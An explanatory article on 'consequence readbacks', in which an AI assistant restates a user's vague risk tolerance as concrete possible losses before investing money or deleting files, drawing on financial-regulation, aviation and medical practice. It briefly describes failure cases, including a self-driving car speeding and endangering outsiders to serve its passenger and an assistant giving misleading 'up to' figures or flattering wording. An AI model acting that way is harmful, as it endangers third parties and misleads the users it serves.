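# How an AI assistant can read back a user's risk tolerance as concrete consequences

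## What the assistant reads back, and what the check is meant to catch

AI assistants increasingly buy things, book travel, move files and send messages on a user's behalf. Users tend to say how much risk they accept in a few loose words, which the assistant has to turn into a limit on what it may do. In a consequence readback, the assistant tells the user, before it acts, what could happen under its interpretation of those words. This gives the user a chance to catch a misreading, which is a difference between the risk they meant to accept and the risk the assistant thinks they accepted.

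Suppose a user gives an assistant $10,000 to invest and says "I'm OK with some risk." The assistant takes this to permit a 20% fall in a year. If it announces a "medium-risk portfolio", the user will probably agree without learning what that meant. If it instead says that the user might be down $2,000 a year from now, someone who had pictured losing a few hundred dollars can object.

Suppose a user points the assistant at a crowded drive and says "clean this up, I don't mind losing a few things." The assistant plans to delete 300 files that nobody has opened for two years, 40 of which have no backup. It can usefully describe the loss in files rather than dollars, by telling the user that it would delete 300 files and that 40 of them could never be recovered.

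### Willing and able

Risk tolerance is the likelihood and severity of a bad outcome that a person is willing to accept for a possible benefit. Capacity for loss is how much they can lose without serious harm to their life, regardless of what they are willing to risk. Two people might both accept a possible $2,000 loss, even though it would be a bad year in a large pension for one and next month's rent for the other.

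Advisers often fail to distinguish a customer's attitude to risk from their capacity for loss. *Assessing suitability* (2011), a review by the Financial Services Authority, Britain's financial regulator at the time, found that most advisers considered attitude to risk but many took no proper account of capacity for loss. Of 366 customer files that failed the regulator's suitability rules, 199 failed because the investment did not match the customer's attitude to risk. Some of the files came from firms the regulator already thought risky, so the proportion can't be generalized to all advisers. The count also includes both advisers who misread the customer and those who read the customer correctly but picked the wrong product. The current guidance page for firms from the regulator's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority, is also titled *Assessing suitability* and lists risk profile and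 capacity for loss as separate things to find out.

A consequence readback tests a user's risk tolerance but reveals little about their capacity for loss. A user can confirm that they meant to accept a $2,000 loss and still be unable to afford it. The figure may make them notice this, which "medium risk" would not, but an assistant that needs to know whether they could still pay their rent after the loss has to ask.

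The 2011 review also looked at how firms checked their understanding of a customer, which is about the closest thing in finance to a consequence readback. Many relied on descriptions of risk categories that were too vague to tell one level from the next. The FCA gives the example of an adviser with £50,000 of a customer's money to invest who asked, "1 = Gilts, 10 = China, so where do you see yourself?" (Gilts are British government bonds.) An answer of "five" gives the adviser some information, but neither the adviser nor the customer knows what it means in pounds.

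### Same goals, same beliefs, different choice

An assistant needs this check even if it has learned what the user wants and worked out the odds, because two people who agree on both can still choose differently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives a small example. Nate and Kate are each planning a dinner out. Both value restaurant A, which takes no reservations, more than twice as highly as restaurant B, where a table is certain. Both put the chance of getting into A at 50%. Nate tries A, and Kate books B.

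Suppose B is worth 10 to each of them, A is worth 22 and a failed evening is worth 0. Expected utility, the standard measure in decision theory, is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Trying A scores 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 0 = 11, against 10 for B. An assistant that maximised expected utility would therefore send both of them to A, which would annoy Kate. She gives more weight to the bad outcome than Nate does, and the assistant can't infer this from her ranking of restaurants or her estimate of the odds.

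One could reply that Kate values certainty for its own sake, so the two don't value B equally after all. Clatterbuck and colleagues accept that one can describe the case that way. Either way, the assistant still lacks a fact about Kate that it can't get from her taste in food.

The same paper shows that bets with the same expected value can carry very different risks. A coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 has an expected value of 4.5, and so does one that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. A readback that gave only the expected return would leave out the size of the possible loss, which the user might object to.

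The assistant also can't assume that a user has a typical attitude to risk. In lottery experiments by the economists Holt and Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues summarise, 56% to 81% of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition, while 13% to 29% were risk neutral and 6% to 15% were risk seeking. Risk aversion is the best single guess, but it would be wrong for many people.

### Who repeats, and who checks

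In aviation, a readback is when the receiver of an instruction repeats it so that the sender can check it was received correctly. For example, when a controller clears an aircraft to a new altitude, the crew repeat the altitude, and the controller listens and corrects any difference at once. The controller's check is called the hearback, and a hearback error is a failure to notice that the readback is wrong. The British rule, the CAA's *SERA.8015 Air traffic control clearances*, lists the items that crews must always read back, including route and runway clearances, headings, speeds and altimeter settings. For other instructions, crews can give an acknowledgement that clearly shows they have understood and will comply.

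The US FAA's guidance to pilots, *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, calls readback "mutual verification" because it can expose a number that the pilot misheard or one that the controller misstated. Controllers miss some incorrect readbacks. *Importance of ATC Readback and Hearback* (2025), a paper that Pakistan presented to the UN's civil aviation body, ICAO, lists expectation bias (hearing what one expects to hear), heavy workload and fast speech among the causes of readback and hearback errors.

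Teach-back, the medical counterpart, reverses the roles: the patient restates a clinician's explanation in their own words so that the clinician can check understanding. If the restatement is wrong, the clinician explains it differently and asks again, until the patient gets it right. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) tells clinicians that they are testing their explanation, not the patient. It also warns that a patient who parrots the clinician's words may not have understood them. Asking "Do you understand?" doesn't count as teach-back, since patients tend to say yes whether or not they do. The AHRQ's *Tool*, a shorter guide, explains that some patients wrongly believe they have understood and others are too embarrassed to admit they haven't.

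In a consequence readback, the assistant restates the instruction because, like a pilot, it is the one that received it. Repeating the user's words would be useless, though. Pilots repeat numbers largely because radio is easy to mishear, and the CAA rule does not normally require a spoken readback of instructions that reach the cockpit as data-link text. An assistant reading a typed message has little to mishear either. It could accurately repeat "You are OK with some risk" without revealing the 20%. The assistant therefore restates the meaning, as a patient does in teach-back, by describing outcomes for the user to check.

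That makes the check weaker than either of the originals. A controller knows the intended altitude and has it written down. Observers using the checklist in the ICAO paper note whether controllers compare each readback with their flight strips. A clinician knows the right dose. But a user who said "some risk" may not have had a figure in mind. When the assistant mentions $2,000, the user may be forming a view on the spot, and the figure can bias that view towards $2,000. Clatterbuck and colleagues raise a similar worry about anchoring when people choose from ordered lists of gambles.

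"You could lose $2,000, is that right?" is a yes-or-no question, which clinicians are told to avoid when checking a patient's understanding. The assistant's case is somewhat different because the check is on its own understanding, which it has stated in full, but a user can still say yes without thinking. Even when the user and the assistant agree on the words, the assistant may not act on them correctly. AHRQ reports that many patients who correctly say how much medicine they will take make mistakes when asked to demonstrate the dose. Similarly, an assistant could state a limit of $2,000 and then buy something that can lose more.

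### Six ways to misread the user

The two cases give an example of each kind of misreading that a consequence readback could expose. The figures are illustrative.

| Misreading of | What the user meant | What the assistant took them to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Size of loss | Being down about $500 | Being down $2,000 |
| Probability | A $2,000 loss about one year in fifty | A $2,000 loss about one year in six |
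| Scope | Old screenshots in the downloads folder | Anything old, anywhere on the drive |
| Reversibility | Files go to a bin and can come back | Files go for good |
| Time period | A dip, with the money back before a house purchase in two years | A loss that may still be there on the day of the purchase |
| Whose loss it is | The user's own files | Colleagues' drafts in a shared folder |

Ordinary labels can badly mislead users about the size of possible losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab that shows how three model portfolios would have performed from 1970 to 2014. The maximum loss was 14% for the "conservative" portfolio, 32.3% for the "moderate" one and 44.4% for the "aggressive" one. On a $10,000 investment, those losses are $1,400, $3,230 and $4,440. A user unwilling to lose more than $2,000 might still accept the label "moderate".

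An assistant can also read too much caution into "some risk", which costs the user potential growth. In the same table, $10,000 grew to $389,519 in the conservative portfolio and to $892,028 in the aggressive one. A readback can catch this error if the user replies that they could stand to lose more, but a statement that lists only losses doesn't invite that reply.

Scope covers the kind of decision as well as the number of files. Someone may risk missing a flight but be cautious with a pension. A large German survey by Dohmen and colleagues, which Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss, found correlations of about 0.5 between people's self-reported willingness to take risks in different areas of life. A remark about flights is therefore some evidence about money, but not enough to act on. The number of times a bet is repeated also matters. Many people would refuse a single coin toss that wins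 $1,000 or loses $750 but would accept a hundred of them. An assistant that trades all day is making repeated bets, even if its user hasn't considered that.

A person's short-term and long-term preferences can conflict. An investor who dislikes any fall in value this year will want safe deposits, but may also dread a small pension, which safe deposits make more likely. An investor who says "I'm careful with money" could mean either fear, so the assistant has to say which one it is acting on.

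Who bears the loss may be the easiest detail to overlook, since users usually talk about their own concerns. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who hates being late and whose self-driving car responds by going 30 mph over the limit. The car correctly infers the passenger's caution about lateness but endangers other people to act on it. The user can't consent to that risk on their behalf, so when a readback reveals harm to outsiders, the user's approval doesn't make it acceptable.

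### A proxy or a tool

All of this assumes that the assistant should follow the user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two views. On the proxy view, an assistant represents its user and should copy the user's risk attitude. On the tool view, an assistant is a means to good results, and its developer sets or tightly limits its risk level, much as a pension provider offers a short menu of funds.

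Asking about the user's attitude to risk is one of the most important parts of a proxy's job, because any gap between the user's attitude and the assistant's is a failure even when things turn out well. Suppose an adviser stakes a cautious saver's retirement fund on a wild bet and wins. If people care about risk only as a means to money, the saver has lost nothing. But if they also mind having such risks taken with their savings, the adviser has wronged the saver even though the bet won.

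For a tool, there is less to misread. The developer tests each version and publishes its record (for a travel assistant, say, the percentage of flights missed), and the user picks one. The sentence about $2,000 then works more like a product label, and a user who objects to it can choose another product or none. A developer might also take a middle position and let the assistant follow the user's attitude within guardrails. The user could then correct $2,000 to $4,000 but could not have the whole sum put into lottery tickets.

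Clatterbuck and colleagues favor the tool over the proxy, partly for the moral reason that some users would choose recklessly. Their practical objection is that the usual ways of measuring risk attitudes disagree with one another, and that people are more cautious when real money is at stake than they say they would be in hypothetical choices. This objection is weaker against a consequence readback than against a full proxy, because the assistant needs only the user's agreement about one action, not a model of their whole character. It still has some force, because agreeing to a possible $2,000 loss is easier than living through one.

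They still suggest that an assistant ask the user in some cases. After a bad result, for example, it might tell the user that the outcome had a 20% chance of happening and ask whether to go on making decisions like that. This would suit the investor, who has years of decisions ahead, but it wouldn't help the user whose 40 files are gone.

If the assistant doesn't ask, it needs a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that someone who decides for a person of unknown risk attitude should assume the most cautious attitude within reason. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this rule counts losses but ignores forgone gains, which can matter just as much to that person. Their objection seems right for the $10,000. Buchak's rule looks better for the files, because keeping them takes up a little disk space and the user can delete them later.

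Asking can also serve the developer more than the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to avoid legal liability by having users approve a plan at the last second. They hold that approval is genuine only if the user has access to the details and enough attention to consider them. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car alerted the supervising driver 0.2 seconds before impact, and prosecutors charged the driver.

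## Turning a vague statement into a sentence about losses

An assistant can turn "I'm OK with some risk" into a sentence about dollars in four steps. It chooses an interpretation of the words, turns that interpretation into a limit, predicts what its planned action could do within the limit, and states the prediction in units the user thinks in. The user sees only the final sentence, but most of the guessing happens earlier, when the assistant fills in numbers the user never gave.

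### From words to a limit

The investor with $10,000 could reasonably mean at least two things by "some risk". They might accept losing a few hundred dollars, so that a loss of more than $500 over a year should be rare. Or they might accept a bad year on the stock market, so that only a loss of more than $2,000 should be rare. "Rare" is still too vague to set a limit, so the assistant has to choose a frequency, say one year in 20, and a date on which to measure the loss, say a year from now. It can then check a plan against the bolder interpretation by testing whether the chance of being down more than $2,000 in a year's time is at most 5%.

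The sentence needs to include a frequency as well as a 20% cap on the loss. Without the frequency, a literal reading of the cap rules out almost any fund that holds shares, since any of them could fall further. An assistant that reads the cap loosely could justify any fund by arguing that a bigger fall was unlikely.

The assistant could also ask the user for the numbers. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, suggests that investment firms ask clients what level of loss they would accept over a given period, instead of whether they feel comfortable with risk (*Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements*, 2023). An open question like this doesn't plant a figure in the user's mind. But many users won't have a figure ready, and the question leaves out frequency. A user who answers "10%" hasn't said how often a larger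 loss would be acceptable, so the assistant still has to assume a frequency and read it back.

### The $10,000 calculation

Suppose the assistant plans to put the whole $10,000 into one fund. It models the fund's yearly return as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation, or spread around the mean, of 12%. Under this model, the return should fall between −6% and 18% in about two years out of three.

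To find the chance of losing more than $2,000, the assistant works out how many standard deviations lie between a 20% loss and the mean:

(−20 − 6) / 12 = −2.17

In a normal distribution, about 1.5% of outcomes are lower than that, or one year in 66. The assistant can also start from a probability and work back to a loss. The lowest 5% of outcomes lie at least 1.645 standard deviations below the mean:

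6 − (1.645 × 12) = −13.7

The 5th percentile is a loss of about $1,370, so the fund should lose more than that in one year out of 20. The same method gives the other percentiles.

| Size of loss after one year | Chance of losing more than this | As a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 31% | One year in 3 |
| $500 | 18% | One year in 6 |
| $1,000 | 9% | One year in 11 |
| $1,370 | 5% | One year in 20 |
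| $2,000 | 1.5% | One year in 66 |
| $3,000 | 0.13% | One year in 740 |

The fund comfortably meets the bolder limit, which allows a 5% chance of losing more than $2,000, but it breaks the cautious limit because it has an 18% chance of losing more than $500. An assistant working to the cautious limit would have to keep some of the money out of the fund. If a savings account pays 3%, putting about $4,800 in the fund and $5,200 in the account lowers the chance of losing more than $500 to 5%. The expected gain falls from $600 a year to about $440, so mistaking a bold user for a cautious one would cost them about $160 in an average year.

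The time period matters too. Over two years, if the years are independent and the assistant ignores compounding, the mean return is 12% and the standard deviation is 17% (12 × √2). The chance of any loss falls from 31% to 24%, but the chance of losing more than $2,000 doubles to 3%. A user who needs the money for a house in two years should hear the two-year figures. For someone who plans to stay invested for a decade, the chance of a fall of more than 20% in at least one year is about 14%, which sounds less remote than "one year in 66".

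All these figures depend on estimates, and the figures for the rarest losses are the most sensitive to errors in them. If the true standard deviation is 15% instead of 12%, the one-in-20 loss grows from $1,370 to about $1,870. Losses above $2,000 become almost three times as common, at one year in 24 instead of one in 66. Real markets also produce extreme falls more often than a normal distribution predicts. So an assistant should rely mainly on the one-in-20 figure, rounded to $1,400, and give anything rarer only as a rough number. If the forecast is wrong, better wording won't correct it, and the user usually has no way to check it.

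### Why "up to $2,000" is false

Under the bolder limit, the user can lose more than $2,000. The assistant's own model predicts a bigger loss in one year out of 66, and the average loss in those years is about $2,400. The obvious wording, "You could lose up to $2,000," is therefore false if read as a maximum. The true maximum is the whole $10,000, provided the assistant doesn't borrow money to invest.

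This could easily mislead someone who takes the sentence seriously. They might decide they could stand to lose $2,000 and never think about $3,000. "Up to" also doesn't indicate how likely the loss is. One user might picture losing $2,000 in an ordinary bad year, while another might assume it would take a crash.

The phrase "up to" also appears in a questionnaire that the Financial Services Authority gave as an example of poor practice in its 2011 review. The question offered customers a product that "could lose up to 15% in a year" and returned 10% on average, a safer product that returned 5%, or a split between the two. The regulator objected that the question was complex and assumed a high level of mathematical ability, and that the three options might not cover what a customer wanted. It didn't object to "up to", although the fund in the example above would lose more than 15% in about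 one year in 25.

An assistant can say "up to" when something other than a forecast limits the loss. For example, a user who buys a non-refundable $400 ticket can lose up to $400 on it. An instruction to sell if the account falls to $8,000 doesn't cap the loss in this way, because the account can drop from $8,300 to $7,600 overnight, before anyone can sell.

A correct version for the $10,000 might read:

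> I'd put all $10,000 into a fund that mostly holds shares. In an average year it would gain about $600, but about one year in three it would lose money. There's roughly a 5 in 100 chance that you'd be down more than $1,400 a year from now, and a 2 in 100 chance of being down more than $2,000. I can't put a cap on the loss. If you had to sell while the fund was down, you wouldn't get back what you'd lost.

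The two probabilities share a denominator because someone skimming "1 in 20" and "1 in 66" could take the second for the bigger risk, since 66 is the bigger number. The expected gain gives a user who wanted more growth something to object to as well. The last sentence covers reversibility, which for an investment depends on the user's plans. A fall in value may reverse if they can wait, but selling makes the loss permanent.

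The statement is already long for someone who only wanted to invest some money. An assistant that has to shorten it should keep the sentence with the two probabilities and the one about the cap, since the user could probably guess the rest.

### The same steps for deleted files

The user with the crowded drive said, "clean this up, I don't mind losing a few things." The assistant has to interpret "a few" and "losing" as well as "this". By most people's standards, 300 files is more than a few. The assistant might reply that 260 of them have a backup, so the user would lose only 40, but the user may consider a deleted file lost even if it has a backup.

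A workable limit would state which folders the assistant may touch, how old a file must be to count as clutter, and how many files with no other copy the assistant may delete. Someone who meant "a few" literally might set that last number at five or zero.

The prediction step then involves less probability and more checking. The assistant knows the files will be deleted, because it is the one deleting them, but it needs to find out which copies would survive. A backup that keeps old versions protects a deleted file, but a folder that only syncs to another computer doesn't, because the deletion syncs too. If the assistant counts synced copies as backups, its figure of 40 will be too low.

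The assistant still doesn't know whether the user will ever want one of these files again, and it can't sensibly estimate the odds. It can give the user the evidence it has, such as when somebody last opened the file, and let them judge.

The assistant also has to say which files it means. An amount is enough to describe a loss of money, but 40 files could be old software installers or the only photos of somebody's grandmother. A full list of 300 file names would be accurate, but few users would read it. Users have a better chance of spotting a mistake if the assistant groups the files by type and folder and names the ones they seem most likely to miss.

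Words like "never" and "permanently" can cause the same trouble as "up to". Suppose that deleted files go into a bin, which the system empties after 30 days. If the assistant deletes them on December 5, the claim that 40 files "can never be recovered" is false until January 4 and true from then on. A user who believed it might not bother to look in the bin while there was still time. "You can undo this" is worse, because it stops being true without warning. Giving the date avoids both problems:

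> I'd delete 300 files that nobody has opened for two years. You could restore any of them from the bin until January 4. After that, 260 would still be in your backup, but 40 would be gone for good. The 40 include 31 photos from 2016 and a folder called "Thesis drafts". I can keep those 40 if you'd prefer.

The user can accept the offer at the end with almost no downside, since keeping 40 files barely affects how tidy the drive is. The investor can't avoid the possible loss without giving up the fund's higher expected return.

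### Testing the sentence

An assistant can test a readback before showing it to the user. It picks two plausible interpretations of the user's statement that would lead it to act differently, and writes a readback for each. If the two readbacks are the same, the user can't use them to catch a misreading.

If the assistant interprets "some risk" cautiously, it would put $4,800 in the fund and say that there is about a 5 in 100 chance of being down more than $500 a year from now. If it interprets the phrase more boldly, it would invest the full $10,000, and the figure would be $1,400. A user who had $500 in mind would object to $1,400, so this wording passes. "I'll invest this at moderate risk" fails because the assistant could say it about either plan. "You could lose money" is true but fails for the same reason.

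The user also has to understand how the sentences differ. The cautious plan has a standard deviation of about 5.7% and the bolder one has 12%. If an assistant read out those figures, the two sentences would be different, but most people couldn't say which one they had agreed to.

A statement can pass the test for one pair of interpretations and fail it for another. "I'd delete 300 files that nobody has opened for two years" distinguishes a plan to delete 300 files from a plan to delete 30, but it doesn't distinguish a plan that deletes only the user's files from one that also deletes colleagues' drafts in a shared folder. One short statement can't separate every possible pair, so the assistant should start with the pairs where a mistake would do the most harm.

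The Financial Services Authority found that one firm had several risk categories, whose investments carried different levels of risk, but described every category as suitable for a customer willing to take "reasonable risk". A customer in the wrong category would have read the same description as one in the right category.

The opposite failure is harder to spot. Mondaq's *UK Upper Tribunal Decision On Obligations Of Those In Investment Management* describes a British firm that invested pension holders' money in three model portfolios called "Global Cautious", "Global Balanced" and "Global Growth". The names suggested three levels of risk, but each portfolio had $4,000 of every $10,000 in the same kind of high-risk offshore property developments, which then failed. The Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the financial regulator's decisions, held that this made all three portfolios high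 risk and the names "Cautious" and "Balanced" misleading.

A pension holder who read only the three names would have seen three different descriptions and had no reason to complain. An assistant could make the same mistake if it based its readback on its interpretation of the user instead of on its plan. It might say "You're willing to be down $1,400 in a bad year", get a sincere yes, and then buy something that could easily lose $4,000. So it has to calculate the figures in its readback from the fund it is about to buy or the files it is about to delete.

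### How financial advisers check a client's risk tolerance

Financial advisers have had to turn vague statements into investments for decades, and regulators have looked closely at how they do it. In the British review, 199 of the 366 unsuitable files failed on the customer's attitude to risk, though the files weren't a representative sample. The review's examples of how the process goes wrong are more useful than these figures.

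The regulator consulted on the guidance in January 2011. Mondaq's *Assessing investment suitability* dates the final version, FG11/5, to March 21 of that year, and Professional Adviser's *Your 30-page guide to assessing investment suitability* reported that only minor wording had changed since January.

In the January text, the Financial Services Authority reviewed 11 risk-profiling tools, most familiar as questionnaires that turn a customer's answers into a risk category. Nine had weaknesses that could produce a wrong result in certain circumstances. The regulator didn't report how many customers had received a wrong category, so the finding doesn't show that these nine tools usually got people wrong.

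Some questionnaires let customers answer "neither yes or no" and gave that answer a middling score. A customer who chose it throughout, perhaps because they didn't understand the questions, could be rated as having a medium appetite for risk. An assistant that chooses a medium-risk fund because a user said "some risk" may be making the same mistake, treating a lack of information as a moderate preference.

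Other tools were so sensitive that changing a single answer moved the customer into a higher-risk category. The regulator warned that the fewer questions a firm asks, the more likely it is to misjudge the customer if it misinterprets an answer. An assistant working from one casual remark is especially exposed to this error. Some tools also blended attitude to risk, capacity for loss, age and investment period into one score, which could hide the customer's actual preference. An assistant that reads back a single "risk score" of six out of ten would have the same problem.

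Many firms checked the resulting category by describing it to the customer. The regulator criticized descriptions that used "some" to say how much of the money would go into a type of investment, because the firm and the customer could interpret the word differently. It was particularly worried that customers would take "some", "reasonable" or "moderate" to mean that only a limited part of their money was at that level of risk. One firm used words like "steady" and "moderate variation" for a category that allowed the vast majority of the money to go into investments whose value could vary significantly.

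It also objected to flattery. Firms described categories as "progressive", "risk aware", "realistic" or "motivated", and one description told the customer "you are a sensible investor". People may accept a category because it flatters them. If an assistant began its readback with "Since you're a realistic investor", more users would agree, but their agreement would be weaker evidence of their risk tolerance.

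The review's examples of good practice are closer to a consequence readback:

- One firm gave each risk category a short, balanced summary, some detail on the risk of losing capital, and a simple chart of how much yearly returns varied.
- Another treated the tool's result as provisional. The adviser discussed it with the customer and recorded whether it reflected the risk they were willing and able to take, with reasons.
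- A third tracked how many customers ended up in a different category from the one its tool had suggested, including how many moved by more than one category.

A developer could copy the last of these by logging how often users correct a readback and whether they ask for more or less risk. If most corrections ask for less, the assistant probably assumes too much risk tolerance by default. A low rate of corrections would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the assistant judges users' risk tolerance well or that users approve whatever it shows them.

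ESMA comes closest to asking for sentences about losses. In paragraph 31 of its guidelines, it tells firms to consider using understandable examples of the losses and returns that different levels of risk could produce, and to assess the client's response. The purpose is to check whether the client understands basic ideas such as investment risk, which isn't quite the purpose of a consequence readback. A client who is startled by a possible $1,400 loss may not have understood what investing involves, or the firm may have misread what they wanted. The firm has to ask which it is, because a better explanation won't fix a plan that is too risky for the client.

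The guidelines caution firms about letting clients assess themselves. Firms should avoid overly broad yes-or-no questions about a client's knowledge and experience, and should keep in mind that people may be more likely to overestimate their knowledge when they deal with an automated system. They should also think about the order of their questions. When a firm fills in answers about a client's experience from its records, it should let the client review and correct each one. The client is then in the same position as someone checking a readback, looking for errors in a view that has already been formed.

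The British review praised a firm for asking customers to confirm that they understood the risk it described and would accept it. ESMA tells firms not to make clients confirm that an investment is suitable, since judging suitability is the firm's job, and says that no signed agreement can limit that responsibility. The two regulators' positions are compatible if the client confirms only what they know about. A user can say whether they would accept a 5 in 100 chance of being down more than $1,400, but they can't be expected to know whether this fund carries that risk. An assistant that asks them to "confirm that this investment is right for you" is asking them to judge suitability, which is its own job.

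### Changes to the guidance by 2026

FCA's *CP26/10* (2026), a consultation that opened in March, has since proposed changing Britain's rules around the guidance to use a single concept of "attitude to risk". According to Simmons & Simmons' *CP26/10* (2026), a summary by the law firm, this would replace several existing terms, including "risk profile", "risk tolerance" and "preferences regarding risk taking". The consultation's own summary listed FG17/8 for withdrawal but didn't mention FG11/5.

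The FCA published its final rules, *PS26/27* (2026), on December 2, and they take effect on June 2, 2027, according to Investment International's *FCA unveils limited scope advice reforms*. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* explains that firms don't have to use complex psychometric tools or detailed questionnaires to assess attitude to risk, and should use an approach proportionate to the advice and the client. This makes sense because some of the tools performed badly in 2011. But a firm that asks fewer questions has to infer more from each answer, so it has more reason to tell the client what it inferred.

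The EU's rules have changed less. A proposed directive, part of the Retail Investment Strategy package, would significantly change the suitability requirements. Arthur Cox's *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026) reports that the European Parliament rejected it on November 12 by 300 votes to 286. The procedure continues, and in *Parliament Rejects RIS Directive, Backs PRIIPs Amendment* (2026), William Fry expects amendments and another vote. ESMA (2026) said in March that it might update its guidelines to reflect the strategy's outcome, so the 2023 version will probably stay in place for some time.

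### Words, percentages and dollars

This guidance gives good reason to avoid vague words, but the evidence behind it is limited. The Financial Services Authority examined firms' files, tools and descriptions and judged how customers might read them. It gave no figures for what customers thought "some" or "moderate" meant, so its review can't show how differently firms and customers usually understood such words. The closest thing to a measurement comes from only one firm, whose own research found that the label "cautious" misled customers. They thought UK and overseas shares were riskier than they would have expected from a category with that name.

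Words for probability, such as "unlikely", "rare" and "a small chance", are as open to interpretation as "some risk". If the assistant uses 5% in its calculation but writes only "unlikely", the user can't see the number and disagree with it. The assistant can keep the word for readability as long as it also gives the number.

There is less evidence about which kind of number to use. ESMA suggests graphs, specific percentages or concrete figures for asking clients how they would react to a fall in value, and doesn't rank them. The argument for dollars is mostly that they save the user some arithmetic. To object to a 13.7% loss, the investor has to work out that it means about $1,370 and then compare that with next month's rent. Dollars also make it harder to forget how much money is involved, since a 14% loss is $1,400 on a $10,000 investment and $28,000 on a $200,000 one.

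Percentages are better when the account balance will change. If the user adds $500 every month, a readback that mentions only $1,400 will be out of date within the year, while "about 14% of whatever is in the account" will still describe the plan. An assistant managing an account like that could give both, starting with the dollars, and recalculate the dollar figure when the balance has grown enough to make it misleading.

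## When a readback is worth the interruption

Even a well-written readback takes up the user's time, and describing the worst case of every $20 purchase would be tiresome. But an assistant that never stopped to check would sometimes act on a misreading that a single sentence could have exposed. To decide whether to show a readback, the assistant can compare the user's average loss, including lost time, if it shows one first with the average loss if it goes straight ahead.

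### The cost rule

Let m be the probability that the assistant has misread the user, and L the loss from acting on the misreading. If the assistant acts without a readback, the user's expected loss from a misreading is m × L.

If the assistant shows a readback, the user always spends some effort, c, reading and answering it. Any further loss depends on whether the assistant has misread them and whether they object.

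| | User objects | User approves |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant misread the user | Probability m × d, costs r | Probability m × (1 − d), costs L |
| Assistant read the user correctly | Probability (1 − m) × f, costs r | Probability (1 − m) × (1 − f), costs nothing more |

Here d is the detection rate, the share of wrong readbacks that the user notices. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct readbacks that the user rejects or queries, and r is the cost of one further exchange to sort things out. Adding up the costs and comparing the total with m × L shows that a readback pays when

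m × d × (L − r) > c + (1 − m) × f × r

A readback is worth the interruption when the loss it prevents, minus the effort of correcting the misreading, outweighs the burden of interrupting the user and raising false alarms.

Suppose m is 0.1, d is 0.35, f is 0.05, c is $1 and r is $2. The right side is then $1.09 and the left side is 0.035 × (L − 2), so the two are equal when L is about $33. If a misreading would cost the user $2,000, a readback saves about $70 on average, at a cost of $1.09. For a $20 purchase it saves only 63 cents, so the assistant should buy the item without a readback.

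These inputs are guesses, and L is especially hard to estimate when the loss is only a possibility. Putting the whole $10,000 in the fund gives a misread user a 1.5% chance of losing more than $2,000. If the user had meant to accept a loss of about $500, their losses beyond $500 would average about $117 a year under the same model of the fund (counting most years as zero), compared with $12 under the cautious plan. The difference of $105 is a rough value for L, and it's still well above $33.

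The misreading harms this user because they mind a large loss more than they value the bolder plan's extra growth. An assistant that counted only average dollars would miss this harm, because the bolder plan earns about $160 more in an average year. So L is better understood as the most the user would pay to be in the plan they wanted.

The rule also assumes that one more exchange fixes any misreading the user catches, and that a false alarm wastes only time. False alarms would do more harm if the assistant dropped a correct plan at the first sign of doubt.

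### When to act and when to ask

Designers made this comparison long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

Horvitz assigns a utility to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. The expected utility of acting is p × (utility of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (utility of an unwanted action), where p is the probability that the user wants the action. Asking usually does less harm than an unwanted action but is worth less than a wanted one. The program therefore does nothing when p is below a lower threshold, asks when p is between the two thresholds, and acts when p is above the higher one.

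Solving the cost rule for m gives a threshold of the same kind. With the illustrative numbers, a readback is worth the interruption only if the chance of a misreading is above 17% for a $20 purchase, or above 0.16% when $2,000 is at stake. An assistant that asked whenever it was less than, say, 90% sure would therefore ask too often about small purchases and too rarely about large ones.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve its decision, subtracts a penalty for each question, and acts without asking if no question offers a net benefit. A readback is a special case in which the user answers yes or no and may be wrong. Horvitz has no separate term for a user who mistakenly says yes, so a designer would have to include that risk in the utility of asking.

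The cost of an interruption also varies. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action bothers users more when they are deep in another task. LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer emails, to give people time to read them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites 2004 experiments showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their task. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that when several tasks rely on the same person, a question about one uses attention that the others may need. The agent can keep working while it waits, though, so a slow answer needn't delay everything. Setting c at $1 also leaves out the risk that users who see too many prompts will stop reading them.

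LookOut let users set the two thresholds themselves. An assistant could similarly let users choose an amount below which it never asks. But a user who sets this at $500 has made another vague statement about risk, since they may not have considered that the assistant could make ten purchases of $400 without asking.

### How people decide that they have understood each other

People make a similar trade-off in conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) argues that speakers and listeners look for evidence that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", rather than perfectly. The criterion is stricter when exact details matter. In a study of British directory enquiries, for example, callers repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time.

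According to Clark and Brennan, people try to minimise the total work both sides do. They will accept a clumsy sentence if the listener can easily fix it, and take more care when a mistake would be serious or difficult to repair. The medium also matters. In an experiment where tutors explained how to assemble a pump, those on the telephone first checked that the student had found the right part and then said what to do with it. Those who typed tended to put both into one message, because changing turns takes more effort on a keyboard. This is a reason for a text assistant to put its readback in one complete message instead of a string of small questions.

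Davies (2006) tested the theory by coding how much effort people put into what they said in recorded dialogues. The data better supported the idea that people minimise their own effort than the idea that they minimise their joint effort. If users of assistants behave the same way, many will say yes to a readback because it's the quickest reply, even when reading it carefully would save both sides work later. The rule would then have to use a lower detection rate.

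### Where to put the checks in a long task

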